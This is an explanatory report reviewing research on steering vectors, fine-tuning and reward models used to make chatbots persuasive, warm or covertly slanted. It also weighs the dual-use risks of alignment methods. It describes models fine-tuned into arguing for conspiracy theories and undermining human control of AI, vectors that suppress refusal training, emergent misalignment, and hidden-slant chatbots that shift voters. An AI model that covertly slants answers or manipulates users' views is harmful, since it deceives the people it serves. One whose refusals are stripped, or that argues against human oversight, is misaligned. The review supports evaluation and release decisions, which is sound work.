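Chang and Ho adapted a benchmark of 600 claims, ranging from well-established facts to conspiracy theories and plainly harmful proposals. A simulated user begins by expressing doubt about a claim, such as "Cats are better than dogs". The original benchmark includes an instruction to persuade the user, but Chang and Ho only name the claim and ask the chatbot for a response. Another language model judges whether the chatbot tried to persuade the user of the claim.

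The researchers made vectors for three personas, "evil", sycophantic and hallucinating, and added them at one of three layers or at all layers together. The steered model took on the personas but attempted persuasion about as often as the unsteered model. With the hallucinating vector at a single layer, attempts to promote conspiracy theories rose from 24% to 28%, while attempts in most other categories fell slightly.

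Another vector, for persuasion itself, came from 36 pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair attempting to persuade and the other not. The pairs were drawn from the benchmark's own topics, which gave this vector an unfair advantage, but it did no better than the personas.

Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. The researchers used a form of LoRA to train one copy of the model on harmful answers written in an "evil" persona. They trained another on about 1,000 arguments for harmless, mostly uncontroversial claims, after removing every argument that relied on deception. The table gives the percentage of first replies that attempted to persuade the user of the claim.

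| Type of claim | Original model | Trained on "evil" answers | Trained on benign persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign fact | 91 | 6 | 93 |
| Benign opinion | 59 | 29 | 72 |
| Controversial | 78 | 30 | 77 |
| Conspiracy theory | 23 | 70 | 59 |
| Undermining human control of AI | 25 | 59 | 33 |
| Plainly harmful | 0 | 82 | 4 |

The last column matters most to well-intentioned developers. Training on truthful arguments about harmless subjects taught the model to argue, and it then argued for conspiracy theories more than twice as often as before. A company that trains a sales assistant could cause the same change by accident. The longest training run took only about four hours on a single GPU.

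Some of the drops in the table may hide persuasion in the other direction. The judge counted only arguments for the listed claim, so a model that argued passionately against a benign fact would score zero. This probably explains part of the drop from 91% to 6%. This way of scoring does not weaken the results for conspiracy theories, where the researchers wanted to count arguments in favour.

The steering result is harder to interpret. Chang and colleagues tested one model, and no human raters checked the judge. They built the persuasion vector from only 36 pairs but used about 1,000 examples to fine-tune on benign persuasion. The persona vectors clearly worked as intended, but there is no comparable evidence that the persuasion vector captured persuasion, so it may have failed because it was a poor vector.

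The experiment also didn't test what a propagandist would care about, which is whether steering makes an argument more one-sided or more persistent when the chatbot has been told what to argue. Prompts and vectors worked well together on summaries, so reviewers should test that combination before concluding that a method is useless for persuasion.

### Why a trait is easier to shift than a strategy

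A chatbot can use the same warm tone in every sentence, but to persuade a doubtful user it has to keep track of the claim it is defending, recognise the user's objection and choose a reply. It may need to concede a point in one sentence and resume its argument in the next.

Ordinary steering adds the same vector in all of these situations. In the formula h′ = h + αv, the added term αv does not depend on what the user has said, although later layers can respond to it in different ways. Ordinary steering therefore suits an attribute that should appear everywhere, such as warmth, better than a sequence of moves that depends on the conversation.

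LoRA changes how the model responds to its input. If x is the list of numbers that enters a weight matrix W, the modified matrix produces:

(W + BA)x = Wx + BAx

Because the added part, BAx, depends on x, training can produce one change when the user objects and another when the user agrees. This difference fits what Chang and Ho found, although their experiment did not isolate it as the cause.

Bas and Novak offer a related explanation for the weak results on public figures. They suggest that steering strengthens dispositions the model already has but can't supply knowledge. A vector might make the model sound like a scientist without making it bring up what Marie Curie discovered. Arguing for one side takes both disposition and knowledge, since an advocate for a policy must know which evidence supports it.

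Their own data only partly fit this explanation. Personality traits and misalignment behaviours did best in the comparison with prompting. But when the researchers varied the steering strength, persona archetypes and formatting habits reached the highest peaks, and misalignment behaviours peaked lower and declined sooner. The ranking seems to depend on which steering strengths are included in the average.

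With more elaborate vectors, the difference between how well steering works on traits and on strategies may be smaller. The vector that Kirk and colleagues trained on whole answers made the chatbot try to befriend people, which is more than a change of tone. Hsu and colleagues vary the steering strength with context. The failure of simple averaged vectors to produce persuasion is therefore weak evidence that either of these methods would also fail.

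### The claim that aligned models are easier to flip

A method's success at making models safer could be a warning that it can also make them harmful. *The AI Alignment Paradox* (West and Aydin, 2024) argues that the better developers align a model with their values, the easier it may become for someone else to reverse those values. Training teaches the model to separate good answers from bad ones. As that separation becomes cleaner, a steering vector can capture it with less unrelated material. Someone who reverses the vector could then change the model's values while leaving its other abilities intact.

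A drawing illustrates this idea but contains no measurements. In the drawing, a strongly aligned model's activations behind answers favourable to Vladimir Putin form a distinct group, so one shift moves a neutral answer into it. In a weakly aligned model, the groups overlap and the same shift often fails to do this.

Their argument also applies beyond steering. A second model could edit an aligned model's answers to reflect other values. The aligned model would help to train this editor because it readily rewrites slanted text as neutral text, and each pair of texts can be reversed to make a training example.

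Researchers could test the steering version directly by building vectors from the same examples at several stages of one model's alignment training. If West and Aydin are right, the reversed vector should work better at later stages for the same loss of fluency. Existing experiments test parts of the argument, with mixed results.

Cleaner separation may not make steering easier. Across 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found almost no correlation between how far apart the two sets of examples lay and how well the vector worked (r = −0.045). This evidence against the paradox is indirect, because they compared different behaviours in one model rather than different degrees of alignment. The toxicity results for summaries also count against the paradox, since safety training apparently made it harder to steer the model in the harmful direction.

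The evidence for the paradox is strongest for refusal. In Siu and colleagues' benchmark, which used three models with two to eight billion parameters, suppressing refusals worked better than reducing hallucination or demographic bias. The two best methods closed more than half of the gap for refusal on two of the models, while no method closed 20% of the gap for bias. Models may separate refusal from other behavior unusually sharply because training creates many clear examples of it.

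A model that had never learned to refuse would answer harmful requests without any steering. Suppressing refusals with a steering vector therefore mostly undoes the refusal training, and doesn't show that the training left the model worse than before. Applying the vector in the opposite direction tends to make a model refuse everything, including innocent requests.

Partisan slant seems to fit a weaker version of the claim, in which alignment training fails to remove a direction that a misuser could exploit but doesn't necessarily create or sharpen it. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) applies identical political pushes to a base model and to the assistant made from it, and concludes that alignment training is shallow and leaves the model's partisan structure intact. This is close to the right experimental design, but the paper used only 12 prompts.

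Kelkar and colleagues found that steering a model towards some roles can reduce sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user thinks, but steering it towards opposite roles may not increase it. They took vectors for general roles from a public library. Steering towards a sceptic, a judge or a devil's advocate achieved on average 68% of the reduction from a purpose-built vector in Gemma 2 27B, and 98% in Qwen 3 32B. Steering towards a peacekeeper, a pacifist or a collaborator had only a tiny and inconsistent effect on sycophancy in Gemma. The Qwen result was not very informative, because the model already agreed with users 84% of the time.

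The successful half of this experiment matters more for a release decision. Nobody had made the role vectors to affect sycophancy, yet they worked almost as well as a vector built from about 2,000 labelled examples. A published vector can therefore have uses that its makers never tested. Finding those uses still takes work, because a vector's name is not a reliable sign of its effect. The "scientist" and "contrarian" vectors reduced sycophancy in Gemma when the researchers steered towards the role, but in Qwen when they steered away from it.

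### Side effects on behaviour nobody targeted

A test that scores only the intended attribute can miss larger changes elsewhere. Siu and colleagues steered models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less demographic bias, and then measured everything else in their benchmark. Social behaviour, which includes sycophancy and attempts to keep the user talking, worsened most, with losses of up to 76%, while reasoning hardly changed.

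Steering against hallucination also shifted how much the models agreed with left- or right-leaning opinions, by anywhere from 25% towards the right to 28% towards the left, depending on the model. A developer who wanted only a more factual chatbot could release one with a new political lean. These accidental shifts are among the few measurements of how far steering can move a model's political answers.

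To limit side effects, the benchmark's standard setting discards any vector that changes the model's responses to ordinary requests too much. Without this filter, steering against refusals and hallucination became more effective, but the side effects often more than doubled. Applying the vector only to relevant prompts reduced the side effects. Someone who did not care about side effects would skip these precautions, so reviewers should report results with and without them.

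*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) found a more serious spillover. Vectors derived from training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, led several open-weight models to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The effect first grew with steering strength, then declined as the output broke down. A reviewer who tested only the narrow task, or only a very high strength, would have missed the effect.

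Steering also changes how a text argues. Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (*When Steering Shifts Discourse*, 2026) compared steered and unsteered answers from three models on 15 features, including formality, contradiction and use of evidence. They ran a separate statistical test for each combination of model, dataset and feature, and 86% of the tests showed a significant change. Ambiguity increased in 94% of the tests for it, and contradiction increased in 91%. Support for claims fell in 49% and rose in 33%.

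Perplexity, the usual check for damaged text, would have caught little of this. Its correlation with the 15 features never exceeded 0.38. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, and an answer can contradict itself in ordinary wording.

Vague and contradictory answers with less evidence might make poor propaganda, although only experiments with readers can establish that. Adarsh and colleagues also repaired some of this damage by adding a second vector to restore a lost feature, such as depth of reasoning. This worked in 78% of the cases they tried, and the intended behaviour survived about 93% of the time. A misuser could apply the same correction, so a clumsy first result is weak evidence of what they could achieve with patience.

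### Whether larger models resist steering

If newer and larger models resist steering, a test on a small model will exaggerate the risk. The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* makes this case. Its author tried to make Google's Gemma 3 models give a false answer to the question "What type of bird is a caracara?" (it is a falcon). The author built a vector from the difference between "owl" and "hawk" and increased its strength until the model either said "owl" or failed at simple programming questions.

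The smaller models gave the wrong answer before they lost their other abilities, while the larger ones became incoherent first. The three smaller models the author tried showed the same pattern on similar questions about a capital city and a planet. The author suggests that large models store facts in several places, which makes a single steering push easier to correct. The author also cites evidence that some models can recover from steering partway through an answer.

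Braun and colleagues found the opposite when they steered summaries written by models from the same Gemma 3 family, as well as from Llama and Qwen. Larger models responded better to steering and lost less quality. The two experiments differ mainly in what the vector had to change. It can make a summary more cheerful or gloomier without contradicting anything the model has learned, but to make the model call a caracara an owl, it has to override a learned fact.

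Larger models may well become easier to steer towards propaganda that emphasises selected true facts, because this is closer to changing sentiment. Making them assert a specific falsehood may become harder. Tam's invented quotations fall between the two, because the model had no stored fact that directly contradicted them.

One reader of the forum post also objected that the author had used the simplest kind of steering, and that better methods might improve along with the models. Another had tested a different technique on Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion parameters and found no clear point at which it stopped working. The author accepted that producing a particular false fact may be an unusually difficult task, but was still worried about the trend with model size.

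Neither side has tested the largest open-weight models, and the largest model in the summary study had 70 billion weights. Reviewers can reduce the uncertainty by testing models of at least three sizes from one family. They should also repeat the test when a much stronger open model appears, because a result from an 8B model could overstate or understate how well the method works on a larger one.

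### Signs of a misleading test

A large effect is suspect if the study has no random control. Kelkar and colleagues added ten random vectors to each model at the same strengths as their role vectors. In Gemma, the random vectors barely changed sycophancy, so the sceptic vector's effect depended on its direction. In Qwen, the random vectors also reduced sycophancy on average, though their effects varied widely. Part of the 98% figure may therefore come from disturbing the model, and so may part of the effect of the purpose-built vector it was measured against.

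Results also look too good when researchers choose the steering strength using the same questions they later use for scoring. If they try nine strengths, one may do well by luck. Kelkar's team chose strengths on one half of the questions and scored the method on the other half, though some overlap between repeated runs remained. Many vendors' demonstrations don't separate the questions this way, and a handful of selected answers is even weaker evidence.

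Multiple-choice scores need particular care. Gemma picked option A 93% of the time, so the researchers had to present each question with the options in both orders. Even a fair multiple-choice test may not predict what the model writes to a user. In one example, the sceptic vector made the model "respectfully disagree" with the user in its written answer but didn't change its choice between A and B.

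An automatic judge that scores manipulation may rate a cartoonishly villainous answer, which no user would trust, above a subtle one that misleads people. Bas and Novak acknowledge that their scores may favour such caricatures. Comparing a judge's scores with human ratings can reveal that the judge is unreliable. Adarsh's team started with 26 features of discourse and discarded 11 because the judge and a human rater did not agree well enough on them.

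A partisan vector may also encode topics instead of opinions. When Tam split the partisan direction into smaller parts, a strongly Republican part responded to tweets about tax collection, immigration enforcement and energy, and a strongly Democratic part responded to tweets about voting rights. A vector built from such tweets could make a model's output score as partisan merely by changing the subject. To rule this out, a reviewer can build the vector from texts in which both sides discuss the same issues, then ask the steered model about an issue absent from those texts.

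## Measuring whether steered output changes people

A steered chatbot can sound strongly partisan without changing anyone's mind. Its users may already agree with it or distrust it, or they may skim an answer for one fact and forget the rest. People may also enjoy a chatbot steered to be warm but think and act as they would have anyway. To find out whether the output has any effect, researchers have to let people use the model and then measure what they think and do.

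### How a randomised trial isolates an effect

Asking people for their views before and after a conversation isn't enough, because views also shift for other reasons. The news may change, or the first survey may prompt people to think the subject over. In a randomised trial, chance decides who talks to the steered model and who joins a control group. If the trial is large, the groups start out alike on average, and anything that affects both of them cancels out:

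persuasive effect = (average view in the treated group afterwards) − (average view in the control group afterwards)

Suppose both groups begin at 50 on a 100-point scale of support for a new tax. The people who talk to the chatbot end at 57, and the control group ends at 52. The chatbot group rises by seven points, but the control group also rises by two, so the effect is five points.

The control group determines what the trial measures. If its members talk to nobody, the trial measures the effect of the whole conversation, including anything people learn about the tax. If they talk to the unsteered model, the trial measures what steering adds, which is more useful for deciding what to release.

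Small effects take many people to detect. By the usual standards (a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), each group needs roughly this many people:

n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

The number of people a trial needs depends on the standard deviation of the answers and the smallest effect worth detecting. If the standard deviation is 20 points, a trial needs about 1,600 people per group to detect a two-point effect. With 100 people per group, it would reliably detect only effects of about eight points or more. A small trial that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that a method is harmless.

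### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

Kirk and colleagues tested a steering vector directly on people in two UK trials, which ran between April and June 2025 and had 3,534 participants in total. They had trained the vector to control warmth, and they applied it to Llama 3.1 70B at five strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1).

In the larger trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk with the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and were due to answer more questions about a month later. Participants were randomly assigned a steering strength, a subject (emotional topics or UK policy), and a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations.

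The table shows how the month of conversations affected people in the larger trial. Each figure is the average for the two warm settings minus the average for the two cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold, in points |
|---|---|
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Impression that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
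| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious or has feelings | +4.9 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | +2.5 |

Because these figures compare warm chatbots with deliberately cold ones, they probably overstate what an operator would gain by warming up an ordinary chatbot.

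Most of the effects peaked at a steering strength of +0.5: engagement, attachment, the sense of friendship and the wish for future companionship. At +1, people liked the chatbot less and were less attached to it, although the people who tested the steered model before the trials had rated it steadily warmer as the strength rose. A reviewer who picks the strength with the highest warmth score could therefore miss the one that affects people most. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already about as warm as their model at +0.28.

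Over the month, people's enjoyment of the chatbots fell while their attachment grew. People rated warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than cold ones in the first session, but only four points more engaging by the twentieth. Their sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew, and it grew faster with warm chatbots. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning that they liked the chatbot less over time but became sadder to stop. They estimate that one more person develops this pattern for every 23 who get a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. The classification is rough because each person's trend in sadness comes from only four weekly ratings.

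Warm chatbots did not detectably improve people's wellbeing. After four weeks, people who used warm chatbots scored almost the same as people who used cold ones on emotional health, a combined measure of general wellbeing, depression and anxiety. Loneliness and social connection hardly differed either. Warm chatbots improved people's mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 points, but this effect shrank over the month.

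The evidence from behaviour is weaker than the evidence from ratings. At the end, participants could spend extra unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The share was highest at moderate warmth, but it also rose with the coldest chatbot, so the warm and cold groups did not differ significantly overall.

Warmth may not be the only cause of these results. On a standard test, the model's sycophancy rose from 37% at a steering strength of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. The trials used a narrower range of strengths, but people may still have been responding partly to the warmer chatbots agreeing with them more.

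So far, the trials show that a steering vector can change how attached people feel and what they believe about AI, but not whether a partisan vector would change anyone's politics. The researchers did collect data on persuasion. People assigned to policy topics rated their support for an issue before and after each conversation, and everyone had weekly tasks about moral dilemmas and about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. The team is keeping these results for a separate paper.

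### Which techniques make a chatbot persuasive

The largest experiments on political persuasion used other techniques. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues. The paper reports 76,977 participants across three experiments, but some people took part more than once. There were 42,357 different individuals, all adults in the UK.

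Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The control group had no persuasive conversation. The average conversation lasted nine minutes. A 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the model moved them by 3.6 points more than the message did.

The researchers compared eight prompts. The most persuasive, an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence, moved people by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two popular campaign techniques did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's views before arguing.

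They also trained models specifically to persuade, which they call persuasion post-training. In one version, they fine-tuned Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This raised the persuasive effect by only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. In the study by Chang and colleagues, fine-tuning had made a chatbot attempt persuasion more often, but here it did not make the attempts more successful.

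A reward model worked better. This is a second model that scores the chatbot's possible replies:

1. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a person's view would change.
2. At each turn of a new conversation, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies.
3. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

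This procedure leaves the chatbot's own weights unchanged. It added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3 for the two Llama models, or about a third. The gain of "as much as 51%" in the paper's abstract is the upper end of the results. The commercial models gained only 0.6 points on a base of 9.8, perhaps because their candidate replies were similar, leaving the reward model less to choose from.

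With the reward model, Llama 3.1 8B became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Building it cost more than its size suggests, because the reward model was itself a customised GPT-4o and the training data came from tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. Someone who obtained a finished reward model would avoid most of this expense.

Other factors mattered less. The researchers estimate that using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training adds 1.6 points. Giving the chatbot personal information about the participant added about 0.4 points. Two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart differed by 3.5 points, though they were thought to be the same size.

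### Persuasion through facts, some of them false

The techniques that worked best all led the chatbot to make more factual claims. On average, each extra claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. The estimated correlation across prompts was strong (0.77), but the true value could be as low as 0.09.

Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Overall, the automated fact-checker rated 81% of claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The reward model reduced accuracy by about two percentage points.

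The false claims probably did not cause the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, suggests in its summary, *How do AI models persuade?*, that a model that states many facts may run out of reliable ones.

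The team also estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training could shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

None of these models used a steering vector, but the results suggest which vectors would be persuasive. A vector that makes a chatbot support its claims less, as steering often did in the tests by Adarsh and colleagues, would probably make it less persuasive. A vector that leads the model to bring up more facts for one side, as Tam's vector sometimes did on the minimum wage, is more worrying. Before running a trial, reviewers can count the checkable claims in steered and unsteered answers. This takes little effort, although it can't replace a trial.

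### When nobody announces the slant

The chatbots in these experiments had instructions to argue a case, but covert bias need not involve any argument. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a politician's speech. A model can shift the emphasis without changing the facts by writing either that the speech was well received but included controversial claims, or that it included controversial claims but was well received.

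Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested chatbots with a hidden political slant on 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. They added secret instructions to GPT-3.5 to make liberal, conservative and neutral versions, and told participants only that they would be talking to AI language models. In one task, each participant acted as a mayor dividing spare money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. Participants proposed a split, discussed it with the chatbot and then revised it.

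Participants from both parties moved towards the chatbot's side. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised that of veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut that of public safety by 6.6. The three versions used similar persuasion techniques, but the conservative one emphasised citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one emphasised equality and vulnerable residents.

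In the other task, participants asked about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a marriage that is harder to end by divorce. Slanted chatbots again moved opinions, except that the liberal version had no more effect than the neutral one on subjects that liberals usually favour. This was because the neutral version had already moved both parties in the liberal direction. Even answers meant to be neutral can persuade, so comparing the liberal version only with no conversation would have made the hidden instructions seem to have an effect they didn't have.

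Only 54% of the people who talked to a slanted version of the model said afterwards that it was probably or definitely biased. The share who notice may be even lower in ordinary use, since the question itself raised the possibility of bias. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that people who noticed the bias resisted it better, but their sample was too small to rule out such an effect.

*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai et al., 2024) studied slant that nobody had added deliberately. The researchers recruited 935 registered US voters during the 2024 presidential campaign, when Joe Biden was still the presumptive Democratic candidate. In the study, 695 voters discussed Biden's and Donald Trump's policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo for five exchanges, while the other 240 wrote down their own thoughts about the candidates. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade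 anyone, but all three tended to favour Biden.

Each voter divided 100 points between the two candidates at the start and end of the experiment. Biden's average share rose from 50.8 to 52.4 among those who talked to a model. This increase was 1.5 to 2.3 points larger than the change in the control group, depending on the model.

The paper also reports that Biden's lead in votes grew from 0.7% to 4.6%, which looks like a much larger effect. This measure counts anyone above 50 points as a Biden voter, so an undecided person who moved from 50 to 51 would count as a new Biden vote. About 24% of the undecided participants moved towards Biden. The average change in points better measures how far people's views shifted.

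Undecided voters moved further towards Biden when the replies favoured him more strongly, but Trump supporters did not show the same pattern. Among them, Llama 3, the most slanted model, raised Biden's share by less than one point, while GPT-4, the least slanted, raised it by more than three. Some of these voters resented the bias and became firmer in their support for Trump. This suggests that subtle slant may be more effective on opponents, although the link between slant and persuasion was not statistically significant in this group.

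Phan and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that leading models frequently manipulate users' opinions. The data show that the conversations shifted voters' opinions, but not that manipulation caused the shift. Potter and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell which features of the conversations were responsible, and some voters may have learned something accurate about a policy.

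Other experiments have had similar results. Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, report that voters who discussed a policy with a model moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's measured position. This shift is at least as large as the effect of professional campaign advertising. People who were interested in politics or familiar with language models were no more resistant than others.

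*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) used a chatbot with hidden instructions to change how people rated immoral acts. The prompt describes the chatbot as a dialogue coach "with neutral position", then instructs it to raise low ratings and lower high ones without stating the direction. Extreme ratings tend to become less extreme the second time people give them, even without persuasion, so experiments like this depend heavily on a control group that also rates the acts twice.

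### Warning people about bias

A warning about political bias can weaken a chatbot's influence. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to change their minds in three rounds of conversation. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing party. A stronger warning also included a photo of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

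Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points with the strong warning, which is 28% less persuasion, and by 0.93 points with the lighter one, which is 23% less. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. People who read the strong warning wrote more and argued back more, so they had not lost interest in the conversation.

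Both warnings protected people from the chatbot's influence more than a general notice that AI can be biased and that companies try to correct this. A standard disclaimer under every answer may therefore do little, while naming the side the chatbot favours helps people resist. Fisher and colleagues found no such protection among people who noticed the bias themselves, but their sample was much smaller and they did not assign awareness at random. People in their study may also have noticed the bias only after it had influenced them.

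Even with the strong warning, almost three-quarters of the persuasive effect remained. Because the chatbot was correcting mistakes, the warning also made people less willing to accept accurate information. A propagandist could exploit this by accusing a fair chatbot of bias.

### Paid attention and fading effects

All these trials required participants' attention. Kirk and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with bonuses for completing each week, and Fisher and colleagues required at least three messages. Outside a study, people can stop reading a political argument whenever they like. Hackenburg and colleagues describe attention as a critical bottleneck, because their most persuasive conversations were long and full of information. AISI also reports little evidence so far of anyone using such systems for malicious persuasion at scale.

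The participants did, however, show some interest in the conversations. Those in Hackenburg's study could stop after two turns without losing their fee, but they stayed for seven on average. Many in Potter's study said they would like to discuss politics with the models again. Both groups had agreed to take part in a study, so these figures are better evidence about willing participants than about the general public.

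The objection applies most strongly to a chatbot that debates politics with strangers. A slanted assistant can influence people while they do something they already wanted to do. In Fisher's study, 81% of the opening messages about obscure subjects were a version of "What is this?", which people also ask chatbots outside experiments. Demand for AI companionship also exists already, without a campaign to create it. In Kirk's larger trial, a third of participants said beforehand that they had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so every day.

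Effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after a month, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. Potter and colleagues did not test whether the effect in their own study lasted, but they cite an experiment in which GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories for more than two months. They also note that campaign messages tend to work less well close to an election.

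A rough calculation shows how much reach and persistence matter. Suppose a slanted chatbot moves its users by 3.5 points and 40% of the effect lasts until an election. If one voter in ten has such a conversation, the average view across all voters shifts by:

0.10 × 3.5 × 0.40 = 0.14 points

If half of all voters do, the shift is 0.7 points. Mainly the owner of an already popular chatbot could realistically reach either number. The calculation assumes one conversation per person, and repeated use could make the effect larger or smaller. In Kirk's trials, belief that AI is really conscious rose after a month of warm conversations but not detectably after a single one. The chatbot's appeal, however, declined with use. None of the political results above come from people who used a slanted chatbot for weeks.

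### From opinions to actions

A change on a survey scale may not lead anyone to vote, protest or give money. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found, in tests with 14,779 people, that conversations with a chatbot made them more likely to sign real petitions and donate to charity. But it found no correlation between how well a chatbot changed attitudes and how well it changed behaviour. Providing more information helped change attitudes but had no detectable benefit for changing behaviour. Counting factual claims may therefore help reviewers predict which steered models will change opinions, but not which ones will get people to act.

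*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The model was better at changing attitudes and getting people to donate real money. It had instructions to explain what each donation achieves, such as the measurable results of a given sum. The canvassers had to work in writing, so the result may not apply to doorstep conversations.

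### Testing a political steering vector on people

The missing experiment would combine Kirk's method with Hackenburg's measurements. Potter and colleagues came close. They used a steering method to make two Llama models less left-leaning, but they tested only the models' output and did not have voters talk to the steered versions.

A useful trial would have at least four groups: one that has no conversation, and three that talk to the unsteered model, the unsteered model with a partisan system prompt, or the steered model. Comparing the last two would show whether the steering vector persuades people better than a prompt anyone can write. Detecting a two-point difference would require 1,600 people per group, or 6,400 across four groups, which is expensive for a small research team but feasible for a large company or a government institute.

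The researchers should test more than one steering strength, since the most extreme setting may not be the most influential. They should also ask people again after a month. To limit the harm to participants, they can choose minor policy questions and explain the deception afterwards, as Fisher and colleagues did. Kirk's team may be able to answer part of the question sooner, because its unpublished data include people's support for policies before and after they talked to the chatbot at each of the five strengths. Those data could show whether warmth alone makes a political argument more convincing.

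## Estimating what release adds for a would-be misuser

How much more a misuser can do after a steering method is released depends on who they are and what they already have. People who worry about alignment research tend to consider all the available methods together, while people who publish a particular method compare it with what is already public. Much of their disagreement comes from this difference.

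### The case for concern

Ball and Hackemann argue that alignment research helps censors and manipulators. In their view, the training that makes a model withhold bomb-making instructions can just as easily make it withhold historical facts. Their paper won the Outstanding Position Paper Award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, as LMU Munich's *ICML 2026* (2026) reports.

Every form of alignment suppresses or alters some output, so they need a way to tell misuse from ordinary use. They count an application as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression and access to information, or if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or challenge the decision. By this standard, a company that openly sells a conservative or socialist chatbot is probably not committing misuse, but one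 that secretly gives a general-purpose assistant a political slant is.

They divide developers' control over a model into three stages: filtering the training data, adjusting the model in post-training (the further training that turns a base model into an assistant), and controlling it at run time with system prompts and classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. The table gives their comparison of these stages.

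| | Training-data filtering | Post-training | Run-time control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The pre-training pipeline | Model weights | The running system |
| Computing power | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

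Filtering is the most thorough method because a model can't describe an event that none of its training texts mention, unless someone supplies the information later. Post-training leaves the knowledge in place, and users can sometimes recover it with clever prompts or more training. A steering vector doesn't fit neatly into the table because it needs the weights, as post-training does, but takes about as few resources as run-time control. Post-training can also take fewer resources than the table indicates, since LoRA sometimes works with ten examples.

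Some developers of alignment methods have acknowledged the problem. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) describe how Anthropic trained a harmless assistant without human ratings of harmlessness. The researchers wrote a short list of principles, had the model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to them, and trained it on the rewritten versions. A model then compared pairs of answers and chose the one that fitted a principle better. These 182,831 comparisons replaced human ratings of harmlessness in the final stage of training.

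Someone who wanted a different attribute would mainly have to change the principles. Bai and colleagues expect that the method could also change a model's tone or personality, and they concede that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". They consider the rewriting stage especially accessible because it doesn't need reinforcement learning, which is harder to run. Anthropic repeated the warning in a policy memo that recommends the method.

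*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) applies the same concern to artificial general intelligence (AGI), hypothetical AI that surpasses people at virtually all intellectual work. Successful alignment reduces the danger that an AGI will try to take control from humanity because its goals differ from those its makers intended. But it increases the danger that the makers will use the AGI to take control of everyone else, because it reliably does what they want.

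They call this a tradeoff rather than a strict dilemma because some safety research may reduce the first danger without adding to the second. Their example is robustness, which keeps a model's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs without changing the behaviour itself. Steering methods exist to change behaviour, so they are on the riskier side.

The argument depends on the premise that catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard without alignment, since nobody could get an unaligned system to carry out a plan. That is plausible for the field as a whole, but it gives a developer little idea of how much releasing one new steering method adds when many obedient chatbots are already available. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also describe their conclusion as speculative and suggest only that a milder version of the tradeoff might apply to current systems.

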